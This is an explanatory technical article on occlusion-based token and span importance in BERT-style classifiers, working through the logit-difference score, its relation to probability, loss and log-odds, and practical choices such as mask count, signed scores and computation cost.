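# Masking-based token and span importance in BERT-style models, and the logit-difference score

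## How a BERT-style classifier reaches a decision, and what occlusion asks of it

Occlusion is a way to find out which parts of an input a trained model's output depends on, by covering or removing a part, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. In text, the part is a token (a word or a piece of a word) or a span (a run of consecutive tokens, such as a phrase). With BERT-style classifiers, the usual procedure replaces the chosen tokens with a special mask token and measures the drop in the logit, the raw score the classifier gives a class before converting its scores into probabilities.

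BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is an encoder, a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and turns every token into a vector, but does not generate text. Encoders are much smaller than the language models behind chatbots, and people still use them to score large amounts of text with little compute. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists document retrieval, filtering training data for larger models, and reward modelling, in which one model scores another's answers. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the encoder ModernBERT, adds detecting toxic prompts. If a toxicity filter blocks someone's message, they may reasonably want to know which words caused it.

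### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 WordPiece tokens. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. It also puts a classification token, [CLS], at the start of every input and, when the task is to compare two texts, a separator token between them. The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192.

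Each token then has its own learned vector, or embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in base-size BERT. The network adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text of a pair. ModernBERT drops the position vector and instead encodes position in the next step, using a method called rotary embedding.

That next step is attention, which lets tokens exchange information. Base-size BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In a head, every token's vector yields a query, a key and a value, and with these stacked into matrices Q, K and V the head computes

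softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. In words: the head multiplies one token's query with the keys of all tokens, scales the results, turns them into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT, set the products with later tokens to minus infinity, which brings those weights to zero. BERT leaves this out, so each token draws on the words before it and the words after it.

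From the first layer on, no vector represents one word alone, and changing a single word can change every vector in the network. Because a word's contribution can't be read from its final vector, occlusion has to change the word and run the whole model again. ModernBERT is slightly different. Two of every three layers restrict attention to a sliding window of 128 tokens, so a distant word can directly affect the start of the text only in every third layer.

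To classify a text, the network needs one vector for all of it. BERT uses the final vector at the [CLS] position. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also describes mean pooling, which averages the final vectors of all tokens. With mean pooling, masking a word affects the result both by changing its neighbours' vectors and by changing its own vector in the average.

The classification head sits on top. In the simplest case it is a table of weights with one row w_k for each class k, and it computes

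z_k = h · w_k,

the dot product of the text vector h with that row. The number z_k is the logit of class k. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a three-way sentiment classifier reads the film review "entirely predictable and lacks energy", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, and gives it invented logits of 2.1 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and −1.2 for positive. The exponentials are 8.17, 1.35 and 0.30. Dividing by their sum, 9.82, gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. The predicted class c is the one with the largest logit, here "negative".

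Cross-entropy loss measures how wrong a prediction is during training. It is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave to a stated class y, normally the correct one. The loss for the review is 0.18 if its correct label is "negative" and 3.48 if it is "positive". Loss is zero only when the model puts all its probability on the stated class, and it has no upper limit. Computing a loss therefore requires choosing a class, whereas the model produces logits for every class whether or not the input has a label.

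This recipe is still in use. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) fine-tuned BERT and two related models to sort entities into categories, making three passes over the labelled data. Its BERT classifier was a single linear layer on the final [CLS] vector, as in the original 2018 design.

### Where the mask token comes from

Before the encoder is trained on those labelled examples, a much longer stage called pretraining sets its weights using unlabelled text, which for BERT was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Guessing the next word, the usual task for language models, would be pointless because attention in both directions gives the network direct access to that word. Devlin and colleagues instead used a fill-in-the-blank task called masked language modelling.

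The procedure selects 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random. Each selected token has an 80% chance of being replaced by the mask token, [MASK], a 10% chance of being replaced by a random token, and a 10% chance of staying the same. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", the last word may become [MASK], become "apple", or remain "hairy". A sequence of 500 tokens would have about 75 selected positions, about 60 of them holding [MASK]. The network predicts the original token at each selected position, and only those predictions count towards the loss.

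So during pretraining, the mask token marks a hidden word that the network has to predict from context. Pretraining doesn't teach the network that the token can stand for no word, which is closer to what someone explaining a classifier would like it to mean.

The mask token never appears in fine-tuning, where the labelled examples are ordinary sentences. Devlin and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason their pretraining recipe also includes random and unchanged tokens. In their tests, the mismatch has almost no effect on accuracy when fine-tuning can adjust the weights. On MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model pretrained with masks alone reached 84.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, against 84.2% for the standard mixture. The gap was wider (94.0 against 94.9) when they used BERT's vectors as fixed features for recognising names, without adjusting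 the encoder.

Those scores are for unmasked text. Occlusion creates the opposite mismatch, because a classifier fine-tuned on whole sentences receives one with a mask in it. Some of the change in its output may come from that unfamiliarity, and Devlin and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure how much.

This account changes slightly for later encoders. BERT was also pretrained to decide whether one passage really followed another, using the [CLS] vector of an input that contained masks. Warner and colleagues removed that task from ModernBERT because it added overhead without improving results. It had supplied the only pretraining loss that acted directly on the [CLS] vector, so a ModernBERT classifier learns to use that vector only from mask-free examples.

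The share of tokens masked in pretraining has also changed. ModernBERT's pretraining masked 30%. Park and colleagues trained encoders until more data no longer helped and found that lower masking ratios suit classification and higher ones suit retrieval. A 150-million-parameter model averaged 89.5 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, with 6% masking and 87.5 with 50%. Their UltraBERT mixes sequences with 5% and 50% masking in a 4:1 ratio. An input with half its tokens masked is therefore ordinary for UltraBERT but well outside the original BERT's pretraining range, so anyone who masks long spans should probably check how their encoder was pretrained.

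### What would the output have been without this part?

That is the question behind every occlusion score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the general form as a subtraction, which for a span S of a text x reads

R(S) = f(x) − f(x\S).

Here f is the output being studied and x\S is the input with S covered. A positive R means that S raised the output, and a negative R means that S lowered it.

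The second term of the subtraction is hard to compute because classifiers take complete inputs, and few can process a missing value. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko addressed this problem in 2008, in a general method for explaining classifiers. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) describes how they treated the feature as unknown. They ran the classifier with each value the feature could have had and averaged the predicted probabilities, weighting each value by how common it is in the data. They could then compare the probability of a class with and without knowledge of the feature. One of their measures, the weight of evidence, takes the odds p/(1 − p) in both cases and subtracts the base-2 logarithms. If a class has probability 0.8 on the full input and 0.5 with the feature unknown, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the feature carries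 two bits of evidence. With only two classes, the natural logarithm of the odds is exactly the gap between the two logits, so this early score was already close to a difference of logits.

When averaging weights replacement values by their overall frequency, it ignores the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues object that a red pixel is very unlikely in the middle of a clear blue sky, however common red may be elsewhere. Averaging is also slow. Their own version, which sampled replacements to fit the surrounding pixels, took between half an hour and five hours per image.

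The best-known version of occlusion skips the averaging. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car with lettering on it, the network's strongest feature responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. These are single test images chosen for display, but the car illustrates that strong activity in a network does not mean the decision depends on it. This is the main reason to intervene on the input instead of only inspecting the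 network's internal activity.

A grey square also adds edges and a colour to the image, and a network may respond to both. Samek and colleagues warn of such artefacts and mention filling the patch with plausible content from a generative model as a remedy. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that needs less computation, which fills the patch with random pixels to lower the risk of accidentally introducing new features.

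Text makes occlusion harder because a word can't be partly faded out. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with its own meaning, and the classifier will respond to that meaning. A substitute word adds its own evidence, and the effect of a mask token depends on what the network has learned to do with masks. An occlusion score on text is therefore always a comparison between two particular inputs, and the score for the same word can change with the replacement.

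### Erased words before BERT

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, gave occlusion its first well-known form for text. They trained three recurrent networks, which process words one after another, to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Then they erased a word and looked at the loss on the correct label. In the notation of loss, their importance score for a word S is

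(L(x\S) − L(x)) / L(x),

averaged over all test sentences that contain the word. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, but that version could never exceed 1, and their tables contain a score of 104.) So the score was a relative change in loss and involved no logits. It also followed the correct label, not the predicted one. The two coincide when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the score shows which words pushed it away from the truth, and this suited Li and colleagues, who wanted a tool for error analysis.

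It worked rather well for that purpose, because a person can see at once what went wrong in both of these examples. Erasing "revelatory" from "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which was labeled negative, gave a score of −0.90 in the best of the three models, a bidirectional network with gated memory. This means the loss fell by 90%. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which was labeled positive, gave −0.83.

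Dividing by the original loss is harder to defend. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 103. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to the same 0.35, the score is only about 9, because the original loss was ten times larger. Negative scores can never go below −1, so a few very confident predictions can dominate a word's average. This affects one of the main findings, that the highest-scoring word reached 104 in the two-directional network ("masterpiece"), 32 in its one-directional counterpart and 8.3 in a plain recurrent network ("pathetic"). Li and colleagues credit the gates with a better focus on sentiment words. That may well be right, but a network that is simply more confident would also produce larger scores, so the ratio alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

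These recurrent networks had no symbol for a hidden word. BERT, released two years later, has a mask token in its vocabulary, and masking a word became the obvious way to erase it in a fine-tuned classifier. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses masks on BERT for a different purpose. It hides one word of a sentence from the pretrained model, then hides a second word as well, and uses the change in the vector at the first position to measure how much the second word helps to predict the first. This technique maps relations between words, such as grammatical ones, and does not involve a classifier.

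## Computing the score for a token or a span

Applied to a fine-tuned classifier, masking produces one number for each word or span, the logit-difference score. Computing it takes nothing more than the ability to run the model and read its logits:

1. Run the classifier on the full text x, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled. Record the predicted class c and its logit z_c(x).
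2. Choose the units to score: word pieces, words, phrases, sentences or a sliding window of fixed width.
3. Take one unit S and replace every piece in it with [MASK]. Leave [CLS], [SEP] and all other tokens alone, so that each keeps its position.
4. Run the classifier on the masked text x\S and read the logit of the same class c, even if another class now has the highest logit.
5. Report Δz_c = z_c(x) − z_c(x\S).
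6. Restore the original tokens and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next unit.

[CLS] has to stay unmasked because the classification head uses its final vector, so masking it would disturb every prediction. Deleting a word instead of masking it shifts every later word one place to the left, so BERT adds a different position vector to each of them. The logit then changes because of both the missing word and the shifted positions.

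### A worked sentence

As an example, a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, scores the review "the script is charmless but the acting is superb". We assume the tokenizer splits "charmless" into "charm" and "##less", so the nine words make ten pieces. All logits in this example are invented. On the full sentence, the classifier gives 2.40 for positive and −2.10 for negative, so c is "positive".

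| Masked unit | Logit of "positive" | Δz_c |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.40 | |
| superb | 0.50 | +1.90 |
| charmless | 3.30 | −0.90 |
| is (the first one) | 2.35 | +0.05 |
| the acting is superb | 0.20 | +2.20 |

"Superb" has a large positive score because masking it greatly lowers the logit of "positive". "Charmless" has a negative score because masking it raises that logit, which means the word counted against the class the model predicted. The first "is" scores close to zero, so it is unimportant in this comparison, but a word can also score near zero because another word carries the same evidence.

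Now suppose that masking "superb" also raises the logit of "negative" to 0.80, which flips the prediction. Using the new top logit would give 2.40 − 0.80 = 1.60, which has no clear meaning because it subtracts the logit of one class from that of another. Holding c fixed avoids this, and the flip is worth recording separately. The score of 1.90 alone doesn't determine how far the probability of "positive" falls or how far the loss rises, since both also depend on the logit of "negative".

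The sign of the score depends on the word's context. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei, et al., 2019) gives an example in which occlusion assigns "interesting" a negative sentiment score in "not interesting", because the sentence becomes less negative without it. If the predicted class is "negative", the same word has a positive Δz_c. These scores are correct even though they disagree with a sentiment dictionary, because they measure how the logit changes when the word is removed.

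### Building the unit

The first complication is words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose masking only "charm" gives −0.10 and masking only "##less" gives −0.80, because the remaining "charm" is praise. Neither equals the −0.90 from masking both pieces. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, score each piece separately and give the word the larger of the scores. With signed scores, that rule would give "charmless" −0.10, even though it is the most strongly negative word in the review. They describe their importance scores as positive numbers, which would avoid the problem, but the subtraction they define can be negative and includes no absolute value. Masking all the pieces of a word at once, as in step 3, makes the rule unnecessary.

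The number of masks is a separate choice. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) replaces a whole word with a single [MASK], however many pieces it has. This makes no difference for most words, which are a single piece, but it shortens the input by one token for "charmless". Using one mask for a long phrase would shift the later words by many places. BERT was also pretrained with one mask for each hidden piece, so a single mask in place of "the acting is superb" suggests that one piece is missing instead of four. One mask per piece therefore seems the better default, although it produces long runs of masks, which are rare in BERT's pretraining.

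Larger units need a rule for where they begin and end. For sentences, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) splits the text at line breaks and then applies the English sentence tokenizer from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. It computes token scores first and then combines them into sentence scores. Masking the whole sentence in one run can give a different result, because a span's score does not always equal the sum of its words' scores. *COCKATIEL* (2023) occludes single words or whole clauses, depending on how detailed an explanation the application needs.

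The size of the unit also affects how well scores carry over from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deletes parts of prompts and checks whether different language models give those parts similar scores. The median agreement between pairs of models is 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The study used generative models and deletion, so the figures may not apply to masking in BERT. Still, they are a reason for caution about claiming that a word matters for the task, rather than just for the classifier being tested.

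Long spans tend to have larger scores because they contain more words. In the worked sentence, "the acting is superb" scores 2.20 and "superb" alone scores 1.90. Dividing by the number of words reverses the order, with 0.55 for the longer span and 1.90 for "superb", because the three filler words add little to the score. The raw score is the effect of losing the whole span, while the divided score is the average effect per word, which favours short, dense units. Comparing a span with others of the same length in the same text is probably fairer than using either score, though it takes more model runs. At a minimum, a published span score should include the span's length.

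### Signed or absolute

Many researchers drop the sign and rank words by |Δz_c|. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that papers often omit this detail and that readers may have to find it in the code. In the example sentence, a signed ranking puts "superb" first and "charmless" last, while an absolute ranking puts "charmless" second.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much keeping the scores' signs matters, using RoBERTa, a model built on BERT's design, which they had also fine-tuned on partly masked texts. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and continued until every token was masked. They then measured the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for masking tokens at random. A higher number means that the scores were better at identifying important tokens.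 On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, leave-one-out reached 51.6 with signs and 16.6 without. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task, it reached 40.2 with signs and 28.5 without.

Part of that gap comes from the test itself. A signed ranking removes words that support the label, such as "superb", and leaves opposing ones, such as "charmless". This can push the model to the opposite label and its accuracy below what it would reach with no text. An absolute ranking removes words from both sides. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair and leave the judgement to the reader. The signed score still holds strictly more information, because the absolute score can be computed from it but not the reverse. An absolute ranking suits finding which words affect the logit in either direction.

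### Two-part inputs and long texts

Some classifiers read two texts, such as a question and a passage. Masking the question can change the logit a lot, but the resulting score isn't comparable with a passage sentence's score because, as *Surrogate Fidelity* explains, deleting the question removes the task rather than a piece of evidence. Restricting the comparison to passage sentences lowered agreement between models only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.404. But the size of the disturbance that a deletion caused in one model then accounted for much more of the size of another model's scores, 0.425 compared with 0.108 when all segments were included. Ranking the two kinds of text together can therefore change what someone concludes.

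Madsen and colleagues mask only the first text of each pair, partly because masking the question makes no sense in tasks where the model answers from a document. This is reasonable for documents, but they apply the same rule to paraphrase detection, where the two sentences are equally important, so half the evidence gets no score. Li, Ma and colleagues treat the premise and hypothesis of an inference problem separately. In one of Chiang and Lee's datasets, the model picks among five answers to a question, and the scores are for the words of the question. Which part to mask therefore depends on where the evidence is, and each part needs its own ranking.

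Software often cuts off text beyond BERT's 512-token limit without warning. For example, one attack in OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking text classifiers, keeps the first 510 pieces and adds [CLS] and [SEP]. A word beyond the cut gets a score of exactly zero because the model receives the same input whether or not the word is masked. Replacing a long span with a single mask, or deleting it, can also bring text from beyond the cut into the input. If one mask replaces a 20-piece sentence, 19 pieces from beyond the cut enter the input, and the change in the logit reflects both the new text and the missing sentence. Using one mask per piece keeps the cut in the same place.

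### What the runs cost

A text of n words needs n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each masked word. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, write that this may take too much computation to explain every decision of a system in use, but that it suits checks before release and audits of selected cases. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. With one mask per piece, all the masked copies have the same length and need no padding. TextAttack, a Python library for attacking text models, sends 32 inputs at a time by default and stores the results to avoid repeating a run. At 32 inputs per batch, the 201 runs for a 200-word review fit into seven batches.

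Scoring every span takes much more computation than scoring every token. A text of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 spans of consecutive words, because there are n spans of one word, n − 1 of two words, and so on down to one span of n words. The nine-word review above has 45 spans, and a 200-word review has 20,100. If the words do not have to be next to each other, the nine-word review has 511 possible sets, and a 200-word review has far too many to score.

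There are several ways to cut the number for the 200-word review:

- Limiting spans to five words leaves 990.
- A five-word window that moves one word at a time needs 196 masked runs, and one that moves five words at a time needs 40. The second can cut a phrase in half, with "not" at the end of one window and "interesting" at the start of the next.
- A syntactic parse that joins two parts at each step has 2n − 1 units, here 399, counting every word, every phrase and the whole text. It keeps phrases intact but depends on the parser getting the sentence right.
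- Masking whole sentences first and then only the words of the top-scoring sentences could bring the total to about 50, if the review has ten sentences of equal length and the two highest get a closer look.

The last of these can miss important words. Masking all of "the script is charmless but the acting is superb" removes evidence for both classes, so the sentence may score close to zero even though "charmless" and "superb" have strong effects. The search would then never score any part of it.

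Searching for the best order in which to mask tokens takes far more computation than leave-one-out. Madsen and colleagues tested a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial orders and tries every possible next token for each. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, up to about 400,000 for 200 tokens, which they found infeasible for long texts such as full film reviews. Beam search raised the score from 51.6 to 56.4 on SST-2 and from 40.2 to 41.1 on bAbI-2, so leave-one-out came close with a small fraction of the computation.

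Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values without running the model once per token. They assign each token a variable that ranges from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (switched off) and treat the output as a smooth function of these variables. One backward pass gives the slope for every token. The algorithm estimates the curvature and higher-order terms by averaging derivatives along random directions, then runs the model directly for the few tokens with the largest estimated error. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, an assumption they call stability, the number of runs grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. This number doesn't depend on the length of the text, except that it never exceeds about one run per token. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do better by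 more than a constant factor.

Their experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative model, not BERT. Their dials also fade out other tokens' attention to a token instead of replacing the token with [MASK], so the algorithm approximates a different score from the one in step 5. The algorithm also needs the model's gradients, which an outside user of a classifier may not have.

Liaw and colleagues also mention saving computation by reusing stored keys and values from the full run. This helps in a left-to-right model, where removing a token leaves everything before it unchanged. In BERT, a mask changes the vectors on both sides, so little can be reused after the first layer.

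### The score in published work

Chiang and Lee compared the score, which they call occlusion, and three gradient-based methods with human judgement. They fine-tuned base-size BERT on SST-2 and computed each token's score as the logit of the correct label minus the same logit with the token replaced by [MASK]. Three paid annotators marked the important words in each of 100 reviews. Chiang and Lee took the same number of top-scoring words and measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Occlusion reached 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the instructions to the annotators, while the gradient-based methods reached 0.34 to 0.47. Occlusion tied for its best result when annotators marked words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, which is close to what the score measures. Agreement with people doesn't show whether a score describes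 the model, because the model may rely on words that no person would choose.

BERT-ATTACK uses the same difference to decide which words to attack. For each word, it takes the correct label's logit on the original text and subtracts that label's logit on the text with the word replaced by [MASK]. It keeps a set percentage of words with the largest differences, then replaces them with substitutes that BERT proposes until the prediction changes. On IMDB film reviews, which averaged 215 words, the attack made 454 queries per review, and ranking the words at one query each would account for nearly half of them.

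Both of these works compute the score for the correct label, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the class that the model originally predicted, as in step 1. They also use probabilities and delete the word. The choice of label hardly matters for an attack, which only targets inputs that the model classifies correctly, but it can matter a lot for an explanation. Chiang and Lee's SST-2 model was right on 91.2% of held-out reviews, so the two labels usually match there, but on their question-answering dataset the model was right only 48.5% of the time. About half of the correct-label scores on that dataset would explain an answer that the model did not give.

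Reimplementations add further differences. TextAttack includes a version of BERT-ATTACK whose code comments give the formula with [MASK], but the code sets the ranking option to "unk". This option replaces each word with the string "[UNK]", BERT's symbol for text that its tokenizer can't represent. Deleting the word is a separate option, and the code's description links "unk" to a different attack, TextFooler. TextAttack also applies softmax to the model's outputs if they are not already probabilities, then ranks words by one minus the probability of the correct label. Within one text, this gives the same order as ranking by the fall in probability, but the order can differ from ranking by logit difference when there are several classes.

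OpenAttack's version of BERT-ATTACK also uses "[UNK]" and softmax. Its loop for building the altered copies stops one word early, so it never tests the last word of a text. In "the script is charmless but the acting is superb", the last word, "superb", has the highest score.

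## How the logit difference relates to probability and to loss

In the review of the charmless script and the superb acting, masking "superb" gives a score of 1.90 and raises the logit of "negative" from −2.10 to 0.80. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.43, and the loss for that class rises by 0.84. If the logit of "negative" had stayed at −2.10, the score would still be 1.90, but the probability would have fallen only to 0.93 and the loss would have risen by 0.06. The same logit difference can therefore correspond to increases in loss that differ by a factor of 14, depending on the other logits.

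### From logits to loss

The loss for class c is −log p_c. Writing out the softmax gives

L(x) = −z_c(x) + log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)).

Masking a span changes every logit from z_k to z_k − Δz_k. When we subtract L(x) from L(x\S), the first term contributes Δz_c. The second contributes the logarithm of a ratio, Σ_k exp(z_k − Δz_k) divided by Σ_k exp(z_k). Since exp(z_k) divided by the sum over all classes is p_k, the probability of class k on the full text, this ratio equals Σ_k p_k exp(−Δz_k). Moving Δz_c inside the logarithm gives an exact result:

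ΔL = log Σ_k p_k exp(Δz_c − Δz_k).

The formula contains only differences between logit changes, and each class counts in proportion to its probability on the full text. When the changes are small, exp(a) is close to 1 + a and log(1 + a) is close to a, so

ΔL ≈ (1 − p_c)Δz_c − Σ_{k≠c} p_k Δz_k.

The first term multiplies the logit difference by 1 − p_c, the total probability the model gives to the other classes. The second adds to the loss whenever a competing logit rises. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same weights for gradients and concludes that the probability of a class captures an input's full effect on the loss, while its logit captures only part. The same is true of masking, because ΔL = log p_c(x) − log p_c(x\S).

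The approximation is poor when a confident prediction changes a lot. For "superb" it gives 0.05, but the true value is 0.84. It never overestimates, and the shortfall is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after masking, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *XPASC* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2022) uses that divergence as an occlusion score to find which words matter to models trained on automatically generated labels. The divergence takes all classes into account and can't be negative, so it can show that a word matters but not which class the word supports.

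### When the model is already confident

If masking changes only the logit of the predicted class, the exact formula becomes

ΔL = log(p_c + (1 − p_c) exp(Δz_c)).

The table applies it to a logit drop of 2 at four confidence levels. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| p_c on the full text | p_c after masking | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 1.43 |
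| 0.9 | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.931 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.0063 | 0.0064 |

If a token's logit falls by 2 while the other logits stay fixed, its loss rises about 225 times as much when its probability starts at 0.5 as when it starts at 0.999. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so when a token's probability is close to 1, the softmax is saturated and a large change in the logit can have little effect on the probability or the loss. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama 2, gives a more extreme example. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats. A logit change that large implies a large change in the network's internal activations, which is often what an investigator is looking for.

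Saturation causes the same problem for gradients. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) covers methods that trace a language model's output to its training data. It shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.999, the loss gradient is a thousandth the size of the log-odds gradient, so confidently predicted tokens contribute almost nothing to a loss-based analysis.

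Saturation is the main argument for using logits, but whether it is a flaw depends on the question. Someone whose message a toxicity filter blocked may want to know whether the filter would have let it through without a certain word. If removing the word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.993, the filter would still have blocked the message, and the tiny fall in probability is the right summary. If they want to know which words made the filter so confident, the fall in probability is much less useful.

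Saturation has little effect on how words rank within one text. With the text and the class fixed, the fall in probability, the rise in loss and the fall in log-odds depend only on p_c(x\S), and all three grow as it falls. They therefore rank the words in the same order, apart from ties caused by rounding. Saturation matters when someone compares scores between texts, adds them up or averages them. The raw logit difference is the only one of these scores that can rank the words differently, and the reason is a drawback: it leaves out changes in the other classes' logits.

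### Logits that shift together

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 3, 1 and 0, and masking a word turns them into 1, −1 and −2. The logit-difference score is 2, but every probability is the same as before, and so is the loss. If masking a different word instead gives 3, 3 and 0, the score is 0, although the probability of the predicted class has dropped from 0.84 to 0.49 and is now tied with that of the second class.

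The added number can depend on the input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to alter an explanation of VGG19, an image classifier, without changing the model's output probabilities for any image. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the model's last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit.

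They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients of a chosen output to find the image regions that matter for it. When the output was a logit, the altered network's heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. When it was a probability, the heatmaps were the same as the original network's. More training wouldn't remove the fault, since the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so has zero gradient with respect to it.

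The algebra behind this result doesn't need gradients. If t is the added term, the logit difference of the altered network is Δz_c + t(x) − t(x\S), so a fine-tuned BERT classifier can be manipulated in the same way. For example, if someone multiplied one entry of the first word's final vector by 10 and added it to every logit, words that affect that entry would receive large scores, but no prediction would change. The distortion would probably be less tidy than a bright corner, because in BERT every word can affect the first word's vector. Lerma and Lucas write that much of their argument extends to methods based on finite differences, but their demonstrations all use gradients on images, and they altered the network on purpose. Their proof that logit scores can mislead doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary text classifiers.

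There is some reason to expect masking to cause only a modest shift shared by all the logits when the classification head is linear. The gradient of the loss for each row of weights is (p_k − t_k)h, where h is the text vector and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. With two classes this also holds for Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning BERT, because the two rows receive equal and opposite updates. The average logit is the dot product of h with the average row, which keeps its small random starting values (or shrinks, if training includes weight decay). This limits the shared shift but doesn't rule it out, because masking can change h a great deal and the loss doesn't penalise changes in the average logit. A mask token may also push logits in a consistent direction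 because it is unfamiliar to the model. Anyone with access to the logits can check for a shared shift by comparing their average with and without masking.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) replaces the tokens of 300 sentences step by step and records the probability of a language model's predicted next word after each step. This test is adapted from one that recorded the raw logit. The paper uses the probability instead because the logit can move in the opposite direction.

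### Four ways to remove the shared shift

All four scores below ignore a shift that is common to every class, and none needs an extra model run.

- **Margin:** the logit of the predicted class minus that of one named competitor r. Its change under masking is Δz_c − Δz_r.
- **Mean-centred logit:** z_c minus the average of all the logits.
- **Log-odds:** log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), which equals z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k).
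- **Log-probability:** log p_c, whose fall is the loss change ΔL.

The table below again uses logits of 3, 1 and 0 for the full text. The model predicts the first class, and the margin is measured against the second.

| Logits after masking | Δz_c | Fall in margin | Fall in mean-centred logit | Fall in log-odds | Fall in log-probability | p_c after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
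| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.74 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The log-odds of class c seem to be the best default. Masking lowers them by Δℓ = log Σ_{k≠c} r_k exp(Δz_c − Δz_k), where r_k = p_k/(1 − p_c). This is the formula for ΔL with class c left out and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the other logits don't change, Δℓ equals Δz_c exactly, so the log-odds do not saturate. Unlike the raw logit, they also stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. The change in loss can always be computed from Δℓ and p_c as ΔL = log(p_c + (1 − p_c) exp(Δℓ)). The weight of evidence that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used in 2008 is Δℓ in bits.

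The log-odds merge all the competing classes into one, so they don't show which competitor gained. The margin does, so it suits questions such as why a classifier chose "contradiction" over "neutral". But it ignores every other class, as the last row of the table shows. The margin should use a competitor chosen before masking, because the second-placed class can change from one run to the next.

Mean-centring gives every class equal weight, however implausible. If masking lowers only the third logit, from 0 to −6, p_c rises only from 0.84 to 0.88, but the mean-centred score is −2, which suggests that the word counted strongly against the predicted class. With dozens of classes, changes in the logits of irrelevant classes could make up much of the score.

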